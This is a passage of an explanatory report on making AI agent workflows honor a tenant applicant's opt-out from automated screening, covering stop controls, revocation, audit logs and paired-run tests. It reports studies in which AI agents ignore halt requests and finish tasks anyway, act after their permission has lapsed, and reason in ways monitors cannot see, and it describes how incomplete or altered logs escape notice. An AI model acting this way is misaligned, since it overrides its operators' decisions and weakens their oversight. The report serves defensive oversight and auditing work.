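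Choosing among job applicants is closer to choosing a tenant. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to select candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI's advice favored one group, they favored it too in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers and had less at stake than a leasing manager, who would have to deal with the tenant afterward.

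Reviewers don't always defer, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of neglect to investigate. When a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score, the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had information from the caller and from other records. This suggests that reviewers catch more errors when they have their own evidence and weighing it is part of their job.

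The order in which people see information also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to think before receiving them, for example by making their own decision first. Explaining the AI's reasoning reduced this reliance less. Participants liked the more effective designs least, so busy staff would probably try to skip them.

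Maria's case is simpler because the manager doesn't need a score, and the gate can keep any earlier score or ranking off the manager's screen.

### Giving Maria a fair chance at the flat

The other 19 applicants may have a ranking within minutes, while Maria's file waits for someone to read it. If the letter agent makes an offer that afternoon, the human review will come too late to affect it. The gate should therefore block every offer for a flat until someone has read all the restricted applications for it. A deadline of, say, two working days would stop one file from holding up the flat for weeks, and the office needs a second trained reviewer for when the manager is away.

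The manager then has to compare Maria with applicants the software has ranked. A manager who sees the ranking first will judge Maria against the top-ranked applicant. The manager could instead receive Maria's file and those of the five highest-ranked applicants in random order, without scores, and judge all six by the same written criteria. At 20 minutes a file, this takes two hours.

This method guarantees Maria a place while the other applicants have to compete for five, an advantage some of them would notice. The manager could remove most of it by first checking her file against the minimum standard that the five finalists met, provided someone can state that standard in words rather than as a score, such as "above 640."

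A landlord could avoid the comparison by publishing fixed criteria and offering the flat to the first applicant who meets them. Maria's place in line would then depend on when she applied, no matter how long the manager took to read her file. Seattle adopted a rule like this in 2016. Such rules favor people who can apply quickly and stop the landlord from choosing the strongest applicant.

The staff time needed depends mainly on how many people opt out. With 1,000 applications a month and a 5% opt-out rate, reading the files takes about 17 hours, not counting people added to the queue by false matches. The landlord may want to charge applicants who opt out a "manual processing fee" to cover this time. Under section 7080 of the California regulations, treating someone differently in price or service because they used a privacy right is discriminatory, unless the difference is reasonably related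 to the value of their data. This fee would be based on a manager's time rather than the value of Maria's data. A landlord might dispute whether section 7080 covers the fee, because the definition of a price or service difference refers to collecting, keeping, selling or sharing data and doesn't mention automated decisions. But section 7221 separately bans retaliation against people who opt out.

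Slower or harsher treatment of applicants who opt out is harder to prove than a fee for opting out. A manager who resents the extra work of reviewing an applicant by hand may leave her file until late on a Friday or look for reasons to reject it. The landlord can check for this by comparing waiting times and approval rates between automated and human review. A difference in approval rates isn't proof of retaliation, since people with unusual finances may be more likely to opt out.

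### Whether a human decision is better for Maria

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examined four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual consideration, and harmful effects on others. He concluded that none of them supports such a right. Human decision-makers are often inaccurate and biased, and the reasons they give may not be their actual reasons. Huq instead proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." He was writing mainly about decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare.

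The evidence on accuracy supports his argument somewhat. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City arrest records that an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Landlords can also be biased. Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins (2021) sent inquiries to more than 8,000 American property managers, who replied less often to Black and Hispanic names than to white ones. Maria Lopez might do better with software that never receives her name, although a model can reproduce the same bias from other details.

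Defenders of contestation reply that average accuracy doesn't help the person whose case the system got wrong. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that people need a way to challenge automated decisions, to protect themselves and to expose errors. This is persuasive, but it mostly supports a right to appeal after the decision, which a landlord could honor by letting software reject Maria and then listening to her objection.

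The argument from dignity supports a human decision from the start. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), hold that some decisions should be made by someone who could one day be judged in the same way. The manager may have rented a flat, lost a job or been late with a payment, and can understand what a rejection means. Huq's supporters could answer that some managers are more sympathetic than others, and that Maria might get one who has no sympathy for her. The argument is also weaker for a landlord than for a judge, because people don't expect to share the burdens of citizenship with a leasing office.

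I don't think accuracy is a good reason to dismiss someone's choice. A patient can refuse the treatment with the better average result, and Maria may have reasons that the averages don't reflect.

 

Huq's argument is therefore stronger against requiring human decisions for everyone than against letting an individual applicant request one. Maria may know that her bank statements look odd because she was paid in cash while caring for her father, and that a person who read her cover letter would understand this. She may also be wrong about her chances. The landlord could help her choose by publishing how long automated and human reviews take and how often each leads to an offer.

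Her choice can also count against her. If managers believe that only people with poor scores opt out, they will read those applicants' files with suspicion. The landlord could reduce this suspicion by adding a few randomly chosen files from other applicants to the manager's queue, without marking who had opted out. Comparing the manager's decisions on the added files with the software's would also give the landlord some evidence about which of the two treats applicants better.

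## Opting out while a workflow is already running

A gate can block a step only if Maria's refusal is in the registry before that step begins. Suppose the leasing office starts its weekly run at 9:00 on March 1, and the intake agent sends her identity details and income to the screening vendor at 9:10. Her email refusing automated handling arrives at 9:14. An employee records her refusal in the registry at 11:02, and the ranking agent is due to start at noon.

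### What the office can still stop

| Part of the run | State at 11:02 | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and letters | Queued for noon and 12:15 | Take Maria's case out of the queue |
| Vendor's screening agent | Still working on her file | Ask the vendor to cancel, and reject any score that arrives |
| Intake agent's permission to order scores | Cached for up to 15 minutes | Revoke it, or wait for it to expire |
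| Vendor's search of court records | Timed out, with a retry set for 11:30 | Ask the vendor to cancel the retry too |
| Message with her details | Delivered at 9:10 | Tell the vendor what it may no longer do with them |

A scheduled retry is easy to overlook because no program is running when someone checks. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an operator can wrongly conclude that a task has ended. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees the local program exit, but another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker there acts on it later. In the paper's small scripted test, which involved no real vendors, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing its authority centrally stopped an action that was already scheduled. The action stopped only when the tool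 due to perform it also rejected requests made under the old authority.

Subagents can also keep running unnoticed after someone terminates their supervisor, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. Cancelling a step may not stop the steps that depend on it. In the orchestrator described in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a cancelled subtask returns a "cancelled" marker as its result, and the subtasks waiting for it go ahead. If the property manager's orchestrator worked this way, cancelling Maria's screening could leave her in the ranking with no score, which would probably put her last.

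### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework that includes commands for pausing or cancelling a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these commands in six open-source frameworks, using small programs without a language model so that only the framework could affect the result. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could finish its work after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. A leasing employee who presses "cancel" cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

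Pausing a run for approval has a similar gap. If an agent asks the manager about Maria and orders her score in the same step, the order can go through before the manager decides. Khan reproduced this fault in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of them, LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request went ahead, while none of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did. The fault occurs only when a model issues both calls at once. Models did this up to 14% of the time in tasks designed to elicit it, but they made changes one at a time in more natural customer-service tasks.

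Restarting the run for the other 19 applicants could also order Maria's score again if the interrupted step had already ordered it. LangGraph reruns an interrupted step from its beginning, so anything the step did before the pause can happen twice.

The protocols between companies guarantee even less. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the stop commands in seven frameworks and protocols. A2A lets an operator ask to cancel one task at a time, but the request may not succeed. Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". None of the seven finds the other agents that have already used a cancelled agent's output.

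Zhan and colleagues tested a working smart-home service in which an assistant had read a faulty schedule and was sending wrong commands to a desk lamp. Rejecting the schedule at its source after the assistant had read it did not stop the wrong commands, and 13 more went through. Stopping the whole team of agents protected the lamp but also stopped the assistant from answering anyone. Their system, Airlock, recorded which agents had read the schedule and blocked only the lamp commands that depended on it. No wrong commands went through, and an unrelated automation agent kept working. In a stress test with 63 agents, however, the record fell tens of seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of faulty actions after the alert.

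The property manager would need a record like this if the vendor's score arrived at 10:30 and the intake agent copied it into the ranking table, because cancelling the vendor's task at 11:02 would leave the copy in place.

*Agentao* passes a cancellation on to background subagents, records how each one ended, and tells the model not to attempt the cancelled action another way. Khan built an external gate that every action must pass through. In tests, it blocked all the failures and added about a millisecond per action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing a stop command at every phase of a run, including while a tool is running or a retry is waiting. It suggests repeating some of these tests thirty times, because faults that depend on timing may appear only occasionally.

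### Asking a running agent to stop

The office could also tell a running agent to stop and rely on it to comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents comply with the "Recuse Signal", a standard text that a server adds to its normal output to ask automated visitors to leave. Like robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers to keep out, the signal relies on cooperation.

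In one experiment, agents had to log in to a server and check its free disk space, but the login message said automated access was prohibited. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 75% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. Llama 3.3 70B registered the message in only 3 of 20 runs and never withdrew. The agents distinguished this message from milder ones, since none withdrew in the 176 runs in which they saw a warning or a request to slow down. But the request to slow down had no measurable effect, and no agent told its operator about the warning.

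The operator's instructions could override the signal. In a smaller experiment with five runs per condition, GPT-4o always withdrew unless its prompt stated that the owner had authorized the check, in which case it went ahead in four of five runs. If the leasing employee's instructions included "you are authorized to process all applications", they might similarly outweigh a notice about Maria.

Stopping an agent partway through was harder. Munirathinam had agents carry out a four-part health check on a server and sent a request to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the request appeared in a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 runs but finished the work anyway. Gemini 2.5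 Flash stopped in 16 of its 20 runs, even though the request was in the command output.

Munirathinam also added software that ended the agent's loop when the halt text appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, while the same models stopped on their own in only 28 of 120. The perfect score is expected because the software doesn't rely on the model to end the loop. The software also had no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt request.

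GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) are old models by late 2026. The tasks were short and harmless, and some agents may just have been finishing up. Ignoring a command in a tool's output can also be sensible, since the command could be a prompt injection. Most importantly, the signal protected servers rather than people. It asked agents to abandon a whole task, whereas Maria's refusal requires the ranking agent to leave out one applicant and rank the other 19.

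### How newer models respond when permission changes

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the closest test of newer models. Agents worked through 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change, such as updating a ticket. Their instructions allowed the change only while an approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of the conditions changed. The agents received no notice, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task without valid permission when no gate protected the service.

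| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, unlike the OpenAI models in Munirathinam's study. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the three models in advance that permission could lapse. But only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. The property manager should therefore have its software send a late refusal to every agent working on Maria's case instead of expecting the agents to look for one. The notice is still only text in a context window, so a later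 compaction could drop it.

A notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the model had requested the final change together with the preparation for it, before receiving the notice.

Even the newest models don't reliably stop when they should. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents doing data analysis stop when an earlier step they depend on has failed. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 23% of those cases. When it was told that a justified stop counted as finishing the job, the figure rose to 79%, but it also stopped more often when it should have continued. No person asked these agents to stop, so the result is weak evidence about how agents handle refusals like Maria's. Still, it suggests that telling the ranking agent that a list of 19 applicants is a complete result might help.

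### Checking at the moment of action

A registry check before each consequential step catches refusals that arrive during a run, but it can miss one entered between the check and the step, even if they are only two seconds apart. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to have the service that makes the change check permission in the same indivisible operation, so that the step happens only if the registry allows it at that instant.

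Santos-Grueiro found that two common agent tools, LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands developer kit, carry out an approved call without checking the approval again. In tests with LangChain, adding a check blocked 28 changes that the unmodified software made after permission had lapsed.

A blocked agent also needs a permitted alternative. In coding tasks where the owner had revoked permission to publish to the live site, the three strongest models published to a separately authorized test site in 11 of 12 runs, because their instructions listed it as the alternative. This is another reason to name the leasing manager in Maria's restriction.

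A single operation can't easily cover two companies' systems. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use permit for one exact action. The other company's service checks the permit and uses it up when it acts. An unused permit remains valid for a fixed time, even if the owner withdraws approval a second after the service issues it. The same gap exists for any credential that a tool accepts without checking the registry.

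### The longest exposure

The longest time that automated handling can continue after a refusal is the sum of three delays:

E = D + L + S

D is the notification delay, from when the refusal arrives until the office stops issuing credentials for the case. L is the lifetime of a credential, and S is the duration of the longest uninterruptible step. In the worst case, an agent gets a new credential just before the office stops issuing them, then starts that step just before the credential expires.

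An employee entered Maria's opt-out 108 minutes after she emailed it. If a credential lasts 15 minutes and the longest uninterruptible step takes 4, automated handling could continue until 11:21, 127 minutes after her email.

| Arrangement | D | L | S | E | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff enter emails, credentials last a day | 108 min | 1,440 min | 4 min | 25 h 52 min | 11:06 the next day |
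| Staff enter emails, credentials last 15 minutes | 108 min | 15 min | 4 min | 127 min | 11:21 |
| Online form writes to the registry, same credentials | 1 min | 15 min | 4 min | 20 min | 9:34 |
| Online form, and tools check the registry at each step | 1 min | 0 min | 4 min | 5 min | 9:19 |

All four are far shorter than California's limit of 15 business days, but if credentials last a day, the agents could still rank Maria at noon. Once credentials are short-lived, the office gains most by getting refusals into the registry faster. It can also reduce S by having tools handle one applicant at a time.

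The formula assumes that nobody renews a credential for Maria's case after the refusal, that every tool checks the expiry time, and that a credential passed to a subagent expires no later than the original. If each of two handoffs created a fresh 15-minute credential, L would be 45 minutes. Clock errors add a little more time. Santos-Grueiro's proof allows for twice the largest error, so an error of up to two seconds on each machine adds four seconds.

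The vendor needs its own calculation. Suppose the office's notice takes 10 minutes to reach the vendor's system, its credentials last an hour, and a records search takes 20 minutes. The vendor could then continue until 12:32, 90 minutes after 11:02. The retry at 11:30 falls within that time, so the office also has to reject any score that comes back.

### Revocation that has to reach every agent

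Revoking a credential can end the exposure sooner than letting it expire, provided the revocation reaches every tool that accepts the credential. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested a case where it didn't. A central service sent a revocation to two receivers, each responsible for passing it to four gates, but the researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gates. That receiver still confirmed and stored the revocation, while its gates allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The researchers chose how to divide the calls, so this proportion doesn't predict how often revocations fail.

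A repeat of the test used a live agent running the older model GPT-4.1-mini. When the revocation reached every gate, the gates denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When one group of gates did not receive it, the agent made 344 more calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. A "message delivered" notice from the vendor is therefore weak evidence that its agents have stopped. The office should ask for confirmation from the system that blocks the scoring.

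A subagent may also be offline when the revocation goes out. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a design in which revoking one agent's authority invalidates everything derived from it, so a subagent that reconnects later fails at its next checked action. That would stop the vendor's 11:30 retry even if the retry program never received a cancellation.

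Revocation also has to leave other people's cases unaffected. *VERA* (2026) covers subagents that receive authority from several agents at once, and aims to remove only the authority that depended on the revoked delegation. The screening agent could then keep working on the other 19 applications. The property manager can get much the same result more simply by using credentials that each cover a single case.

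### Compensating for work already done

Stopping a run doesn't undo the work it has already done. Since the 1980s, database designers have handled this with a method called a saga, which pairs each step of a long process with a compensating step that reverses its effects as far as possible. If the process fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems based on this idea. One of them, STRATUS, has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of completed actions so it can reverse them. The other, SagaLLM, uses a language model to work out how to reverse each step. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes this approach because the model may invent the wrong action or details. The leasing office has few kinds of steps, so it can write the compensating steps beforehand.

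In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state, the person or program undoing the step must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They put 115 of 536 agent tools in their least reversible class. The ratings are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a less reversible class.

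| Step already completed | What the office can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking agent ranked Maria, but nobody has seen the list | Delete the list and rank the other 19 again | Nothing, if no agent kept a copy |
| The manager saw her score | Give her file to a reviewer who hasn't seen it | The manager's impression of her |
| The vendor received her details | Tell the vendor to stop using them for scoring | The vendor has had her information |
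| The letter agent sent a rejection | Send a correction and have a person decide | Maria has read it and may have taken another flat |
| Another applicant signed the lease | Consider her for the next similar flat | She has lost this one |

The office should reverse only the entries that came from Maria's case, which it can find through the lineage record, rather than restore everything from a backup. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, replacing a file with an earlier copy also erased changes that someone else had made since. If the office restored its applicant table to its state at 9:00, it would remove Maria's score along with any application that arrived at 10:00. Deleting the score from an agent's context window is easier, but it doesn't recall a message the agent has already sent.

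Few agent systems help with any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to reverse changes.

A rejection letter fails Waghmare and Sufi's third condition as soon as Maria reads it. A correction can reopen her application if the flat is still free, but if the office has already offered it to someone else, it may have obligations to that person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions before a run and requiring explicit permission for irreversible ones. Under that rule, the office would need to authorize offers and rejections separately from the rest of the run.

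It could also hold all letters after the ranking finishes for at least as long as the longest exposure, 127 minutes. If the ranking ended at 12:10 p.m., letters would go out no earlier than 2:17 p.m. Any refusal that arrived before the ranking ended would then take effect before a letter went out, even if an employee took the full 108 minutes to enter it.

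## Showing from the inside that an opt-out was honored

After a run, Maria may ask the property manager to show that no software scored or ranked her. Suppose her refusal was in the opt-out registry before the March 8 run began. The property manager searches the trace (the stored record of the run's calls, messages and outputs) and finds no request to score case A-2093.

### Why a clean log is weak evidence

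The trace would look the same if an agent had ordered a score through an unlogged route. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, bases a proof on this problem. Two versions of the week could leave identical logs, one in which the agents left Maria's case alone and one in which an agent scored her but the log missed it. Any rule based only on the log must give both weeks the same verdict, so "the opt-out was honored" would be wrong for one of them. The log alone therefore can't support that verdict, but one genuine entry showing that an agent scored her would prove a violation.

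The strength of a clean log as evidence depends on what share of wrongful requests the log captures. Suppose the property manager initially estimates a 5% chance that an agent scored Maria. If the log captures 90% of such requests, a clean log lowers the estimate to about 0.5%. But a request that bypasses the gate may well bypass the log too. If the log captures only 20% of wrongful requests, the estimate falls only to about 4%.

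Zhao recommends settling four things before opening the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the claim "We honored Maria's opt-out" could become "from March 8 to March 12, no agent of the property manager or its vendor scored, ranked or decided case A-2093, as version 1 of her registry entry requires." The records contradict this claim if they show even one violation. They support it only if they cover every relevant action and show no violations. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

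### What an agent reports about itself

The property manager could ask the ranking agent whether it used Maria's file. The model would generate an answer from its context window, which may no longer contain the relevant steps. A "no" would therefore be very weak evidence that the agent didn't use the file, though a "yes" would be a good reason to investigate.

The agent's written reasoning isn't reliable evidence either. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing out any working, even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the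 student about 6 minutes. A ranking agent could presumably compare Maria's income with everyone else's without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### Traces and tamper-evident logs

A trace is better evidence because the harness writes it during the run. It can show which tools the agent called and with what data. But most agents keep their log in a plain file that malicious tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

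A harness can also omit events from its records without anyone interfering. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of five harnesses with a separate log. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had rejected these calls, often because the model sent several at once, and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In the leasing office, a similar fault could hide an attempt to score Maria.

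Careful reading often fails to reveal that a trace has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records and gave the altered and original copies to separate readers. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It usually does this with a hash chain, in which each entry's code depends on the entry and the previous code:

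hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If an employee deletes Tuesday's scoring request on Friday, the codes after it no longer match. But the employee could recalculate them all, so someone outside the company needs to hold a recent code. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that does this by publishing a code for each batch of entries on a public blockchain. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. It added about 48 microseconds per entry and cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

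A hash chain protects only what reaches the log, so Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by making a harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Many operators would have to add even this protection themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dantuluri and Sundi found that none of LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or MCP's authorization rules provides a complete, tamper-evident audit log by default.

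### Comparing two independent records

An auditor can find omissions by comparing the harness's log with a record that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between harness and model, along with the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They looked for entries in only one of the two records. Using rules fixed before the runs, they detected 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, while the check for omissions uncovered calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a leasing workflow would need its own test.

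The property manager already has several records it could compare with its trace:

| Record | Who writes it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gate log | Property manager's IT staff | A call to score or rank Maria, including a blocked one |
| Stored copies of model calls | Model provider | Maria's file in the ranking agent's prompt |
| Itemized invoice | Screening vendor | A paid score for case A-2093 |

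The provider's records and the vendor's invoices matter more to someone who doesn't trust the property manager. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. An invoice is cruder evidence, but a vendor that charges for each score has good reason to list them all.

None of these records would show a leasing employee pasting Maria's bank statements into a chatbot on a personal phone. The property manager can forbid this and restrict downloads, but its evidence will cover only the systems it controls.

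### Asking what depends on Maria's file

Searching the logs for "A-2093" misses data that no longer carries her case number. If the operator has kept data lineage, it can look up every output that depends on her file. The results should include her income figure, the message that delivered it to the manager, and the manager's decision. If they also include a ranking, something went wrong.

The property manager should also run the query backwards from the ranking. If 20 people applied and only Maria opted out, it should return 19 files. Twenty files would reveal a violation, and 18 would suggest that the lineage is incomplete or that the agents also left out someone else.

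A lineage query finds only connections that the software recorded. If someone copied incomes into an unlabeled spreadsheet, the query would stop there.

### Signed receipts from vendors

The property manager's records don't cover what happens on the screening vendor's computers. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time in Figuera's tests.

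In Maria's case, the vendor could sign a receipt for `collect_references` that includes a hash of what it received and returned. Neither the agent nor the property manager could forge the receipt without the vendor's key. But a missing receipt for a scoring request would be weak evidence that she wasn't scored, because the vendor may have failed to issue one or the log's operator may have withheld it. A dishonest vendor could also score Maria and sign a receipt that mentions only references. Figuera acknowledges these limits and puts adoption by services in 2026 at zero.

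The property manager's contract could require the vendor to sign a statement such as "we collected references for A-2093 and computed no score." The statement wouldn't prove that the vendor honored the opt-out, but if it were false, it would help the property manager in a lawsuit.

If the vendor passes work to another company, signed delegation chains can show who handed the case to whom. In *HDP* (2026), each agent adds a signed record to a token that begins with a human's authorization, which in Maria's case would come from the leasing employee. *AIP* adds records of completed work to its chain of permissions.

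In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) examined what happens when an attacker steals one company's signing key. Suppose the key belongs to a court-records company that the vendor uses. If only the company receiving work has to sign the handoff, the thief can forge a record showing that the property manager sent that company Maria's file. Liu and Yu prevent this by requiring both companies to sign. Each record also includes its position in the chain, so a verifier can detect whether one is missing.

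Both signatures cover the details of the handoff. If those details included Maria's restrictions, the vendor couldn't plausibly claim later that it never received them. In a small local test, the average task took 813 milliseconds with this evidence and 771 without it. The handoff fails if the company delegating the work isn't online to sign.

These signatures prove what a company's software released, but not how it produced the result. Liu and Yu assume that the signing software is honest. Someone must also keep the chain consistent across companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that task to whoever operates the orchestration layer, which here is the property manager.

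### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can provide evidence about which software a vendor ran. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's administrators. When the program loads, the chip computes a hash of its code and signs the hash with a key that traces to the manufacturer. The property manager can compare this hash with the hash of a version its auditor has inspected.

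If the inspected program collects references and contains no scoring function, a matching hash is stronger evidence than the vendor's promise. The match doesn't show that the vendor kept Maria's data off its other computers, unless the program also controls where the data can go. The auditor has to inspect each update too, because any change to the code changes the hash. If the program calls a language model elsewhere, that model needs its own attestation.

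The hardware can be attacked. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from a server using equipment costing under $1,000. The attack required physical access, which a vendor has if it owns its servers, so the property manager would be better protected if the vendor used a cloud company's machines.

### Are zero-knowledge proofs practical yet?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. These proofs work well for small, fixed calculations, but they aren't yet practical for verifying an entire agent workflow, which may contain hundreds of model calls. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, which is much smaller than today's best models. Newer methods are faster, but Bindschaedler and colleagues still treat even a proof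 that one logged event complied with a policy as future work.

Even with faster proofs, completeness would remain a problem because the property manager could prove that one ranking used 19 applicants and then run another without proving anything about it.

A simpler cryptographic proof could be useful now. The ranking software can sort its case numbers and combine them into one hash with a Merkle tree. It gives this hash to an auditor, who checks that the list is sorted. To show Maria that A-2093 isn't in the list, the property manager reveals the entries on either side of where it would be, such as A-2091 and A-2096, and the few other hashes needed to check them. Maria doesn't see the rest of the list. This proves that her case number was absent from that ranking, though her income could still have influenced it.

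### The paired-run test

A paired-run test checks for that influence directly. The property manager sets the opt-out and runs the workflow twice, changing only Maria's data between runs. No automated output should change, except those her opt-out permits.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. Let m be Maria's data, r everything else that goes into the run, and A(m, r) the automated outputs that must not depend on her. With the opt-out set, for any two versions of her data, m and m′, and any r:

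A(m, r) = A(m′, r)

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proved that a system violates noninterference exactly when changing the protected input, with the other inputs held fixed, can cause the output to change. An operator who can't inspect the model's calculations can therefore still test for violations with a controlled experiment.

The outputs in A shouldn't include Maria's income figure, because she allowed software to total it, so it should change between runs. The comparison should also stop before the manager's decision, because the manager may legitimately choose Maria in one run and another applicant in the other. The test should use an invented applicant in Maria's place, since a failed test on her real file would score or rank her again.

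Suppose three other people apply. The ranking agent gives each applicant points for their references, then adds two if the applicant earns more than the batch average. The software removes Maria from the final list, but it calculates the average before removing her.

| | Income | Reference points | Total if Maria earns $3,150 | Total if Maria earns $5,100 | Total after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
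| Ana | $3,000 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | $3,700 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Carl | $4,200 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average used | | | $3,513 | $4,000 | $3,633 |

Maria doesn't appear in either ranking. But when her income rises, Ben drops from first place to second, even though nothing about him has changed. The test finds a violation that a search for her name would miss. After the repair, the software calculates the average from the other three incomes, so the ranking no longer depends on hers.

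Two identical rankings don't always mean the opt-out worked. If Maria's income had changed from $3,150 to $3,200, the faulty software would have produced the same order both times. The property manager should repeat both runs with the opt-out removed. If the rankings are still identical, the test data are too similar to show whether the opt-out worked.

### When outputs vary by chance

A language model may rank the same applicants differently in two runs, so one changed ranking doesn't prove that Maria's data caused it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends checking relationships that should hold across runs instead of expecting exact outputs. If Maria's opt-out was honored, changing her data shouldn't change how often each output occurs.

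Suppose the property manager runs the workflow ten times with each income, in random order. Ben comes first in nine runs with the lower income and three with the higher one. If Maria's income had no effect, the labels "lower" and "higher" would be interchangeable. The property manager can shuffle the labels among the 20 runs many times and count how often Ben's first places in the two groups differ by at least six. This would happen in about 2% of shuffles, so her income probably affected the ranking. Tschantz and colleagues recommend this method, called a permutation test, because it doesn't require knowing how the system works internally.

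The property manager could miss an effect of Maria's data by comparing individual pairs of runs to see whether rankings disagree more often when her data differ than when they are the same. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) explain why in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. If Ben comes first 50% of the time with one income and 60% with the other, two runs with different incomes disagree half the time, but so do two runs with the first income. Comparing the frequencies, 50% and 60%, can reveal the difference, given enough runs.

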